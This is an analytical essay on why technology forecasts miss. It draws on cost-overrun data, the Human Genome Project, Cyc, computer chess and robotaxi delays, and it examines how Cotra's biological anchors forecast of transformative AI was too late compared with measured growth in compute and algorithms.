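Suppose a company has budgeted $500 million, including contingency, for a large chemical plant. It compares the plant with a class of similar past projects, here the large process-industry projects in Hollmann's article. About one in ten of those came in at least 10% under budget, half overran by 21% or more, and one in ten overran by more than 70%. The company then decides how much risk of an overrun it will accept. For an even chance of staying within budget, it adds 21% and plans for $605 million. To cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten, it adds 70% and plans for $850 million.

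However, the accuracy of the correction depends on the reference class. The result would have been different if the company had chosen only plants with several new steps, or only standard plants. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about when the method is valid.

Hollmann objects that the method accepts past errors as inevitable, when companies can reduce them by defining a project properly before approving it. He also warns that companies whose projects reliably come in near budget often have the most padding in their budgets, and may spend 5–20% more than companies that return unused money.

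Past overruns are also hard to use as a correction because they mix honest mistakes with deception. Flyvbjerg blames overruns on public infrastructure partly on promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, and a correction that includes this effect would be too large for an honest estimate. Forecasts may also be corrected twice. The RAND team warned that once companies knew about its findings, some would build an adjustment into their estimates, and a reviewer who then applied the equation would count the same cost growth again. Kokotajlo raised the same issue in his reply to Erdil in the 2023 dialogue, since he had already doubled his estimated wait to allow for delays.

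### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, one of the largest research projects of the twentieth century, finished early. It began in October 1990 and aimed to determine the order of the roughly three billion pairs of chemical units, or *bases*, in human DNA. Its American planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, after twelve and a half years, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

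The Human Genome Project had hidden subproblems. Before reading the DNA, laboratories had to copy long stretches of it and put them in order. They first grew these stretches in yeast, but many of the copies turned out to join pieces from different parts of the genome, so researchers switched to bacteria. By 1998, more than halfway through the schedule, the laboratories had finished only a few percent of the sequence. Extrapolating from the number of bases finished per year would have put completion more than a century away.

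Falling costs made up for the delays. The 1990 plan called for methods that could read DNA at 50 cents per base pair, which would come to $1.5 billion for the whole genome, or half the budget. By the end of 2002 the laboratories were paying about 9 cents, at which rate the whole genome would cost $270 million. The basic chemistry dated from 1977, but new machines loaded the samples automatically and read the DNA in thin glass tubes, which replaced the slabs of gel that technicians had poured by hand. Competition also helped, because the public project brought its deadlines forward after the biologist Craig Venter announced in 1998 that a private company would sequence the genome within three years.

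The sequence that the Human Genome Project called finished covered about 99% of the regions that contain most genes, but it lacked about 8% of the whole genome. Much of the missing part consists of short sequences that repeat thousands of times. The machines read a few hundred bases at a time, so assembling these regions was like doing a jigsaw puzzle in which most of the pieces are identical. Biologists knew about the problem in advance, and the project set the regions aside because no available method could read them reliably. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a sequence without these gaps, using machines that could read tens of thousands of bases at once. That sequence still lacked the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023.

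The Human Genome Project finished two and a half years early or about seventeen years late, depending on what counts as finished. Cheaper sequencing put the project back on schedule but didn't help much with the repetitive stretches of DNA, which needed a different sequencing method.

Costs don't always fall with experience either. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined five decades of US data in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* and found that later plants of a given kind had cost more than the first. Much of the extra cost came from things other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site.

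### Which of these records resembles AI research

Transformative AI resembles pioneer plants in the two respects that mattered most in the RAND equation. The technology is new, and nobody has a detailed specification of the finished system. A forecast of transformative AI is more like a plant estimate made at the research stage than one based on a nearly complete design.

AI systems also differ from chemical plants in two important ways. A chemical company commits to a design and then builds it in steel, so a mistake found at start-up can mean rebuilding part of the plant. AI developers can train a small model, find a problem and try again at relatively low cost. If one step in a plant fails, production may stop altogether, whereas an AI system with serious weaknesses can still do useful work.

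Most of the IT projects in Flyvbjerg's data installed or adapted systems for purposes such as payroll and supply chains, using technology that already existed. Although AI systems are also software, these projects are a better guide to how long companies will take to put AI to use than to when developers will invent it. A forecaster who expects the effects of AI to depend on thousands of such projects has reason to worry about the slowest ones.

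The genome project looks more like a forecast that extends a growing input. Its planners knew what they needed to produce, could count how much they had, and had a working method that they needed to make cheaper and faster. People who think more computation and better algorithms will be enough for transformative AI see the field in much the same way. Their opponents can reply that nobody can count the fraction of general ability that AI has reached, and that the missing abilities may be like the genome's repeated sequences. The genome project is also a single case that people remember because it went well, so it can't show how often research finishes early.

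The choice of comparison makes a large difference. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI milestone in four years and hasn't yet corrected for surprises. If her forecast is too low by as much as the average research-stage estimate for the RAND plants, the wait will be about eight years. If her errors follow the same distribution as those in the IT budgets, the median remains four years, but there is about an 11% chance of waiting more than eight years and a 1% chance of waiting more than forty. If she does as well as the genome planners, the milestone will arrive in a little over three years. The first two comparisons treat errors in cost as if they were errors in time, which the IT schedules suggest is too pessimistic.

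A milestone may not require everything on the list. Researchers began using the genome long before anyone had read the repeats, because the parts they most wanted were already available. Transformative AI might similarly arrive while some abilities are still missing, if the rest are enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The seventeen-year delay is more relevant to forecasts of when AI will do every task that people do, because that milestone requires all of the abilities.

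## Cyc and self-driving cars

In 1984 the American computer scientist Doug Lenat started writing down common sense so that computers could use it. Programs of the time could apply a specialist's rules but had no other information about the world, so a skin-disease program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Lenat hoped to fix this with Cyc, a database of facts too obvious for anyone to print, such as that people have to be awake to eat. Its founders published a list of the work ahead, with estimates, so readers can compare their plan with what followed.

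### The plan for Cyc

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned for the project to take about ten years. They would first design a language for recording knowledge and software for editing it, and encode one example of each of the roughly 400 kinds of encyclopedia article. A larger, less trained staff would then enter the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia, about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, entering these articles would take about 150 person-years.

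Their estimate for common sense was less reliable. In the fall of 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, such as the idea that a fuel stores energy for later. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the need would level off at about one new entry for every ten articles, a rate nobody had yet observed. At that rate, the remaining 25,000 articles would require 2,500 more entries, compared with 600,000 if each article kept requiring two dozen.

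In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

| | Rules | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's estimate in 1986 | at least 250,000 | at least 1,000 |
| Total by 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 |
| Total by Lenat's death in 2023 | more than 25 million | more than 2,000 |

The 1995 totals come from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), and the final ones from *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary that a colleague in the field posted to a mailing list. The team changed how it wrote rules, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Lenat's doubled estimate of the effort was about right, but his staff wrote about a hundred times his minimum number of rules and Cyc still couldn't do what he wanted.

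Cyc's expected finishing date kept moving back. In *CYC* (1990), Lenat and Guha gave reasons why the project might finish within five years. In 1995 Lenat wrote that it was reaching closure. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) presented Cyc as ready for use after 31 years. Lenat's company found paying customers, but Liu's *Cyc* puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. It also notes that the company was secretive.

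### What the plan left out

The Cyc team found some of the missing work within the first year. They encoded an encyclopedia article on coke, a fuel made from coal, and noticed that the article never explained why anyone would make coke. Readers take for granted that a product is worth more than its materials, so the team had to add some economics to represent even this short article.

The team had more trouble with two sentences saying that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A reader automatically assumes that Wellington heard the news. For Cyc to reach the same conclusion, the team had to explain why people pass news along. That led them to curiosity and the wish to seem important, and then to a chart of human goals with survival and emotional well-being near the top. Lenat and colleagues admitted that they hadn't expected to need an understanding of human motives.

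Later problems concerned how to write rules down. Cyc at first stored each concept as a form with slots, so the entry for smelting had a slot for its inputs and another for its location. The forms were awkward for expressing facts that relate three things, such as that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, and for expressing what one person believes about another's wishes. The team eventually replaced them with a more expressive logical language.

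The builders had also given each rule a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so they treated most rules as true by default and added statements that one rule was less likely than another. They also found that almost every rule fails in some situations. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in the dark, and they usually can't see each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. The builders had to attach each rule to the contexts in which it holds and write further rules for carrying it from one context to another. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts.

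The 1985 plan included some of this work. The language was an item on its list, and the planners warned that constant additions to it would signal the need for a redesign, but they allowed no extra time for that risk. Contexts appear in none of the plan's eight goals.

A forecaster can count the items on a list correctly and still misjudge what completing it will achieve, which was the most serious error in Cyc's case. Lenat recalled deciding in the 1980s that a million handwritten rules would be a critical mass, after which Cyc could learn more by reading and by machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. He had the million rules on schedule, by 1995, but Cyc never began to learn on its own at anything like the pace he expected, and his staff went on writing rules for decades.

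### Common sense from predicting text

Lenat had considered machine learning and language understanding as alternatives but rejected them because he thought both needed common sense first. His example was a sentence in which police arrested demonstrators because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the police, but it would refer to the demonstrators if the sentence ended with "advocated violence" instead. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about words do not settle such questions, but that anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can answer them easily.

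Researchers later turned puzzles of this kind into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% correctly, little better than guessing between two answers. In 2019 a language model scored 90%, close to human performance. It had first learned to fill in missing words in a very large collection of text, then practiced on tens of thousands of similar puzzles, without being given a list of rules about police.

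During such training, a program predicts a missing word, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely next time. Lenat was right that hardly anyone writes down that the water in a whistling kettle is hot. But people often write about pouring water from a whistling kettle onto tea, and rarely about pouring it into a fish tank. A program that predicts these passages well has learned something about hot water that the passages don't state.

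Puzzle scores alone don't establish common sense, since a program may exploit associations between words without being able to reason about new situations. After Lenat's death, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued more broadly in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense remained undone, and that the language models of 2023 still lacked it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) notes that researchers still haven't settled whether AI needs a resource like Cyc. Nobody has checked which of Cyc's 25 million rules a language model has learned, so the claim that training on text replaced Cyc's list is only approximately true. But the models clearly acquired a great deal of common-sense ability while the list was still unfinished.

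### The bypass reply

Critics can point to Cyc as an example of a list that was far too short, but their opponents can use it too. Their *bypass reply* is that a list of missing abilities may grow as people work on it, but a general method can remove many items at once, including some that nobody had yet discovered. Counting the hidden subproblems on one route would then overstate the remaining work, because the eventual solution may not take that route.

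How much a general method helps depends on when it arrives. Suppose a forecaster lists ten gaps of one year each and predicts arrival in ten years, but the full list, including hidden items, would take 40. After 15 years, somebody finds a method that removes 80% of the remaining 25 years of work, leaving five. The goal is reached in year 20, half the time the full list would have taken but twice the forecast. To meet the original forecast, the same method would have to arrive after two and a half years.

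Cyc's history looks like an extreme version of this example. Lenat had allowed ten years, but language models solved the pronoun puzzles more than thirty years after the project began, so his forecast was too early even with the bypass. Anyone who extrapolated in 2000 from the rate at which Cyc's staff wrote rules, and concluded that machines wouldn't have common sense until the staff had finished, would also have been wrong, because language models bypassed that work.

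The reply is also hard to turn into a predicted date. In 1985 nobody had the computing power or the digital text to train such a model, and the people who knew the problem best thought the approach couldn't work without something like Cyc. A forecaster who listed Cyc's tasks would have had no obvious place on the list for this approach. Someone who tracked the growth of computing power could have extrapolated it, but couldn't have known how much common sense required.

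General methods can also reveal missing items. Language models that write fluently also make confident false statements, which was not a problem for programs that could hardly write. Steve Newman, the software engineer who criticized AI 2027, wrote in a 2023 post on his blog, amistrongeryet, that he knew of no argument that larger models and more training data would produce long-term memory.

### Computer chess

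Forecasts about chess were wrong in both directions. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 39. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter observed that after a decade of work a champion program still seemed more than ten years away. He introduced Hofstadter's law, a joke about jobs taking longer than expected, to describe this.

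But Hofstadter also overestimated what chess required. He speculated that a program would need general intelligence to beat every human player, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without general intelligence. It could only play chess, which it did by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with formulas that its engineers had tuned for the game.

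Deep Blue was also a bypass, but a less useful one than language models, because its method didn't carry over to most other tasks, whereas training on text also improved translation, summarizing and programming. Newman argues that chess had seemed to require thinking only because the only known chess players were people, and that the success of chess programs showed how different the game was from general intelligence. A forecaster who uses an item on the list as a sign of some broader ability has to check how a machine achieved it. If the machine used a shortcut that works only for that item, the broader ability may be no closer.

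### Self-driving cars and the promises for 2020

Engineers usually divide driving into perception, prediction and planning. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to detect objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that avoid the objects and obey traffic law.

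In November 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested all three on a closed air base in California. Driverless cars had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours, and to merge, park and take turns at junctions among each other and cars with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed this Urban Challenge. The organizers had left out pedestrians and traffic lights, so the contestants knew they still had parts of city driving to work on. In 2009 Google hired several veterans of the contest to start its own project, which later became the company Waymo.

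Over the next decade, companies promised driverless cars for dates around 2020.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google co-founder Sergey Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
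| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened a small service in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had several thousand cars in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with its employees in the cars |

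All five forecasts were too optimistic, but they are weak evidence about forecasting by parts. The companies wanted to attract investors, engineers and customers, so they had reasons to name early dates, much like the promoters who understate the cost of a railway. They also didn't publish the estimates behind their dates, so outsiders can't tell which parts they had allowed for. The problems their engineers ran into are more informative.

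In Newman's description, people discover the full difficulty of driving only as they solve it. A car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown trash, and a car that can't handle trash doesn't cover enough miles to encounter many fire crews. By 2023, protesters in San Francisco had learned to disable driverless cars by putting a traffic cone on the hood, and a Cruise car had driven into wet concrete. Newman knew of nobody who had anticipated the cones. An engineer in 2007 could have predicted problems with pedestrians and construction sites, but probably not with people deliberately confusing the car.

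Other problems arose in how the parts worked together. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software then classified her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the software to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software wasn't the only cause, since the safety operator was looking away from the road. But the perception software had detected an obstacle and the prediction software could track a moving object, and the system still failed because the label passed between them kept changing. A forecaster who estimates the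 three parts separately may leave out the time needed to make them work together.

### Why rare cases take so long

A simple model shows how a long series of rare problems can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a driverless car can fail in 10,000 different ways, and the kth most common type of failure occurs in proportion to 1/k. The second type is half as common as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. The share of all failures that engineers remove by fixing the n most common types is

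(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000).

The denominator sums to 9.79. For n = 100 the numerator is 5.19, so the first hundred fixes remove 53% of failures. Suppose also that the car initially fails once every 1,000 miles.

| Types fixed | Share of failures removed | Average miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 30% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 53% | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4,300 |
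| 9,000 | 99% | 93,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of fixes removes about 23% more of the original failures, because the sum in the formula grows roughly with the logarithm of n. A team that fixes a hundred types of failure a year halves its failures in the first year, which looks like excellent progress. But it needs nine more years to remove the next 23% and another ninety to remove the rest.

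The rare types also take longer to appear. In this model, the most common failure occurs about once every 9,800 miles, the thousandth most common once every 9.8 million, and the rarest once every 98 million. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take about 20 years on average to encounter the rarest type. Until someone sees it, that type is a hidden subproblem in the strictest sense.

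The result depends heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. If they fell in proportion to 1/k², the first hundred fixes would remove 99.4% of failures, and a forecaster who extrapolated from early progress would do well. Engineers also don't have to fix one type of failure at a time. A car that slows down for any unfamiliar object in its lane needs no separate rules for ladders and mattresses, which is a small example of the bypass reply. But general caution can cause other problems, since a car that stops whenever it is unsure may block a fire engine.

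The model gives critics a reason to distrust rapid early progress in AI generally, at least in jobs that demand very few failures. The model matters less where people can check the output and correct occasional mistakes.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. Waymo starts in a new city by gradually admitting people from a waiting list. On October 14 it opened rides in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app, after hundreds of thousands of people had used the service there, according to its *From the road* (2026).

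Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to figures from the state's regulator cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars. That is less than a fifth of the 20,000 Jaguars in the 2018 announcement.

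Whether driverless cars arrived late therefore depends on the milestone. If a public service in one group of suburbs counts, they arrived eight years after Brin's forecast instead of five. A service on the scale that Waymo and Jaguar described still doesn't exist, more than eight years after they announced it.

Waymo's expansion has sped up. Its 2020 service covered about 50 square miles near Phoenix. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week. This suggests that much of what the engineers solved in one city carries over to the next. It doesn't show that the rarest failures are gone, since a larger fleet also runs into them more often.

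### What delayed the cars

Regulation explains only part of the delay. California required several permits before a company could charge for driverless rides, and did not let Waymo and Cruise do so throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars since 2015 and imposed few rules, so if permits had been the main obstacle, the promised services would have spread across the state by 2020. Waymo's public service there started that year in a few suburbs and stayed small for some time. Other obstacles were holding it back, probably unsolved driving problems, caution and cost.

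Proving that a car is safe takes time even if it has no faults left. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about 1.1 deaths for every 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Waymo didn't wait for that much evidence before opening its service, and minor crashes give usable statistics much sooner. But a company that wants to limit the harm from faults it hasn't found yet will start in a small area and expand slowly, so some of the delay caused by caution is an indirect result of hidden subproblems.

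Cruise collapsed for several reasons. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. The suspension followed both a rare case that the software handled badly and the company's lack of candor. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition.

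Cost mattered in other ways. When Ford gave up on Argo in 2022, Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Hubbard reports that even in 2026, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Someone has to pay for those miles, and for cleaning, charging and parking the cars. These costs don't make driving harder for the software, but a forecast of how many people will use driverless cars has to include them.

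Nobody has worked out how many years each cause added. Before 2020, the leading companies had plenty of money and at least one state that would let them operate, so the main cause of the delay was most likely driving problems that they had missed or underestimated. Costs and caution probably explain more of the slow growth since then. In an AI forecast, hidden technical problems would delay when a system can do a job at all, whereas costs and safety requirements would mostly delay when many people use it.

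## Cotra's biological anchors forecast and its error

Cyc and driverless cars both took longer than their developers had promised, but the best-known forecast of transformative AI from the early 2020s seems to have put its arrival too late. Ajeya Cotra wrote the forecast in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy and put the median arrival at about 2050. Open Philanthropy called the 169-page report informal, but in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander expected it to affect millions of dollars in grants.

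Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that the forecast's date was about twenty years too late. He couldn't check the date directly, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. He based his conclusion on how much faster the inputs to Cotra's model grew than she had assumed, and on the earlier dates that most forecasters now give.

### How much computation a transformative model needs

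Cotra narrowed the question to when an AI project could afford to train a single transformative model, which she could calculate. She defined the requirement as the computation this training would take with 2020 algorithms.

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Because "training" a brain can mean several things, she used six comparisons, or *anchors*. Epoch AI summarises her median for each in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs.

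| Comparison | Computation needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

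Cotra gave the six comparisons a combined weight of 90% and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. That 10% is similar to the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree.

The three neural-network comparisons carry most of the weight. Cotra calculated them with the formula

training computation = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for 2020 designs being cruder than the brain. P is the number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α determine how much more experience a model needs as P grows.

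H is the *effective horizon*, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a program that answers customers' phone calls, a few words or at most a few minutes may be enough. An ability that evolution tuned over whole generations might require years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible. In the middle of her medium range, H is about 30,000 subjective seconds, or eight hours. The model would then need roughly 10¹⁴ stretches of experience that long, since 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴.

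### When developers could afford it

Cotra then projected three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. After a rapid rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. If algorithms also take two and a half years per halving, the combined growth in effective compute after 2025 is

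2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 times a year.

Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The median was 2040 when she used aggressive settings and 2090 when she used conservative ones.

Every allowance for a hidden difficulty has to enter a model like this as a larger requirement or slower growth.

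### Davidson adds AI that speeds up research

Three years later, Tom Davidson, also writing for Open Philanthropy, extended the model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required, but his median for full automation was 2043, while he put the median for her model at 2053.

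He gives three reasons for the difference. Developers in his model eventually spend more on the largest training run, and AI helps improve algorithms and chips before it can do everything. Developers can also run enormous numbers of copies of a system, which may bring full automation sooner.

In Davidson's central version, a training run of 10³² effective FLOP produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and a run of 10³⁶ produces AI that can do all of them. When AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and the work done each year rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), which is two when half the tasks are automated. If developers ran unlimited AIs on the automated half, the factor could reach 1/(1 − x)³, or eight, but no higher, because people would still have to do the other half. Faster research increases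 effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback cut the time between 20% and full automation by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson kept Cotra's assumption that algorithms for a system that could do everything would double in efficiency every two and a half years, although most measurements in specific fields suggested a doubling every one to two years. He called this conservative and estimated that a faster rate would bring his date forward by two to five years. The two forecasts are not independent evidence about the date, because they share both the requirement and the slow rate for algorithms.

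### The report card of 2025

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with figures that Epoch AI had collected since the forecasts came out. Astral Codex Ten applies the comparison to Cotra's model too. The first assumed figure below is the assumed total divided by the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency.

| Input | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
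| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, although the huge investment in data centers had barely begun when Cotra wrote. Their dates were too late partly because they left out growth in the length of training runs, but mostly because algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%.

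The assumed growth rate depends on the years it covers. Cotra's rates for the period after 2025 imply growth of 2.5 times a year, not 3.6, and Crox's own comparison uses 2.5 for Davidson's model, against a measured rate of about 12. Spending also hasn't slowed as Cotra expected. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow 1.4 times a year. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because total spending also covers running models and smaller experiments.

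Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox had changed more than the growth rates. Davidson's central settings put full automation of the economy at around 2040, and the faster growth moved it to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he admitted that this figure was hard to ground in data. That assumption lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP and brought the central date to 2028. The average across his scenarios was 2030. The growth rates, which are better measured, therefore account for only about half of the shift from 2040.

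### Why a wrong growth rate moves the date so far

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes log(R/C) / log(g) years to rise from its current level C to a requirement R. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ is 3 × 10¹¹ times larger. Effective compute would reach that requirement in 20.6 years if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and in 11.2 years if it grew by a factor of 10.7.

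The same calculation for Cotra's lowest, middle and highest comparisons gives these dates, if growth stays constant from 2020.

| Growth per year | One human lifetime (10²⁸) | Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | Evolution (10⁴¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra, after 2025) | 2033 | 2049 | 2066 |
| 3.6 times (assumed) | 2029 | 2041 | 2052 |
| 10.7 times (measured) | 2025 | 2031 | 2037 |

At her later growth rate, the middle column gives a date within three years of Cotra's. At the measured rate, it gives a date close to those that forecasters now discuss. To move from 2041 to 2031 without changing the growth rate, Cotra would have needed a requirement nearly 200,000 times smaller. Replacing only the 1.3 for algorithms with 3.0 gives growth of 8.3 times a year and a date of 2032 or 2033. So Alexander's claim that this one correction nearly repairs the forecast holds up, at least in a simple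 version of the model.

At the measured rate, even the evolution comparison, which many readers found absurdly demanding, gives a date of 2037, fifteen years before Cotra's median. That date isn't a forecast, because computation in the largest run would have to keep growing 3.6-fold a year until then, a total increase of nearly three billion times since 2020, and developers would probably run short of money or electricity first. The lifetime comparison, at the low end, gave a date of 2025. No transformative AI appeared that year, so the comparison was probably too low.

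### The allowance for hidden subproblems

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved every 16 months. An older survey of six fields suggested that the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months.

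She then slowed the pace to a halving every two to three years, for two reasons. Researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, but they can't yet test algorithms on a transformative model, so progress there has to come indirectly. Such a model might also require progress on "multiple partially-independent sub-problems", such as vision, language and motor control. Critics of decomposition ask forecasters to make this sort of allowance, but Cotra's forecast would have been too late even without it.

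A halving every 16 months means that efficiency grows 1.7 times a year. If the calculation above uses that rate instead of 1.3, effective compute grows 4.7 times a year and reaches the medium-horizon requirement after about 17 years instead of 21. The adjustment therefore added around three and a half years, in line with Davidson's estimate of two to five, and accounts for a little over a third of the gap between the assumed and measured rates. Subproblems were only one of Cotra's two reasons for the adjustment, so their share must be smaller, but she gave no separate figures that would show by how much.

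Most of the error came from the evidence Cotra started with. Later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet but still had plenty left to find for the most advanced models. Cotra had reasoned that progress toward a harder goal would be slower, but algorithms for the hardest tasks improved faster.

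The measurements refute the growth rate that Cotra assumed, but they don't prove that she was wrong about subproblems, because a high growth rate may not cover everything a transformative model needs. The measured 3.0 describes how much less computation developers need each year to match an earlier model's performance, and it depends on which performance they choose. Suppose a transformative model needs both fluent language and the ability to learn on the job for months. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year for language and didn't improve at all for learning on the job, a measurement based on language would still show 3.0. The saving also depends on the size of the model, since some designs beat older ones only at large scale.

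Several of her other allowances also pushed the date back. She raised the lifetime comparison tenfold because a lower figure seemed implausible, gave a 10% chance that all the comparisons were too low, and warned that the model probably overestimated the chances for the near future because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation. She allowed for the opposite bias in later decades, when researchers would probably have found approaches that didn't depend on scaling up 2020 methods. Each allowance was reasonable, but a forecaster who makes several in the same direction can easily overcorrect.

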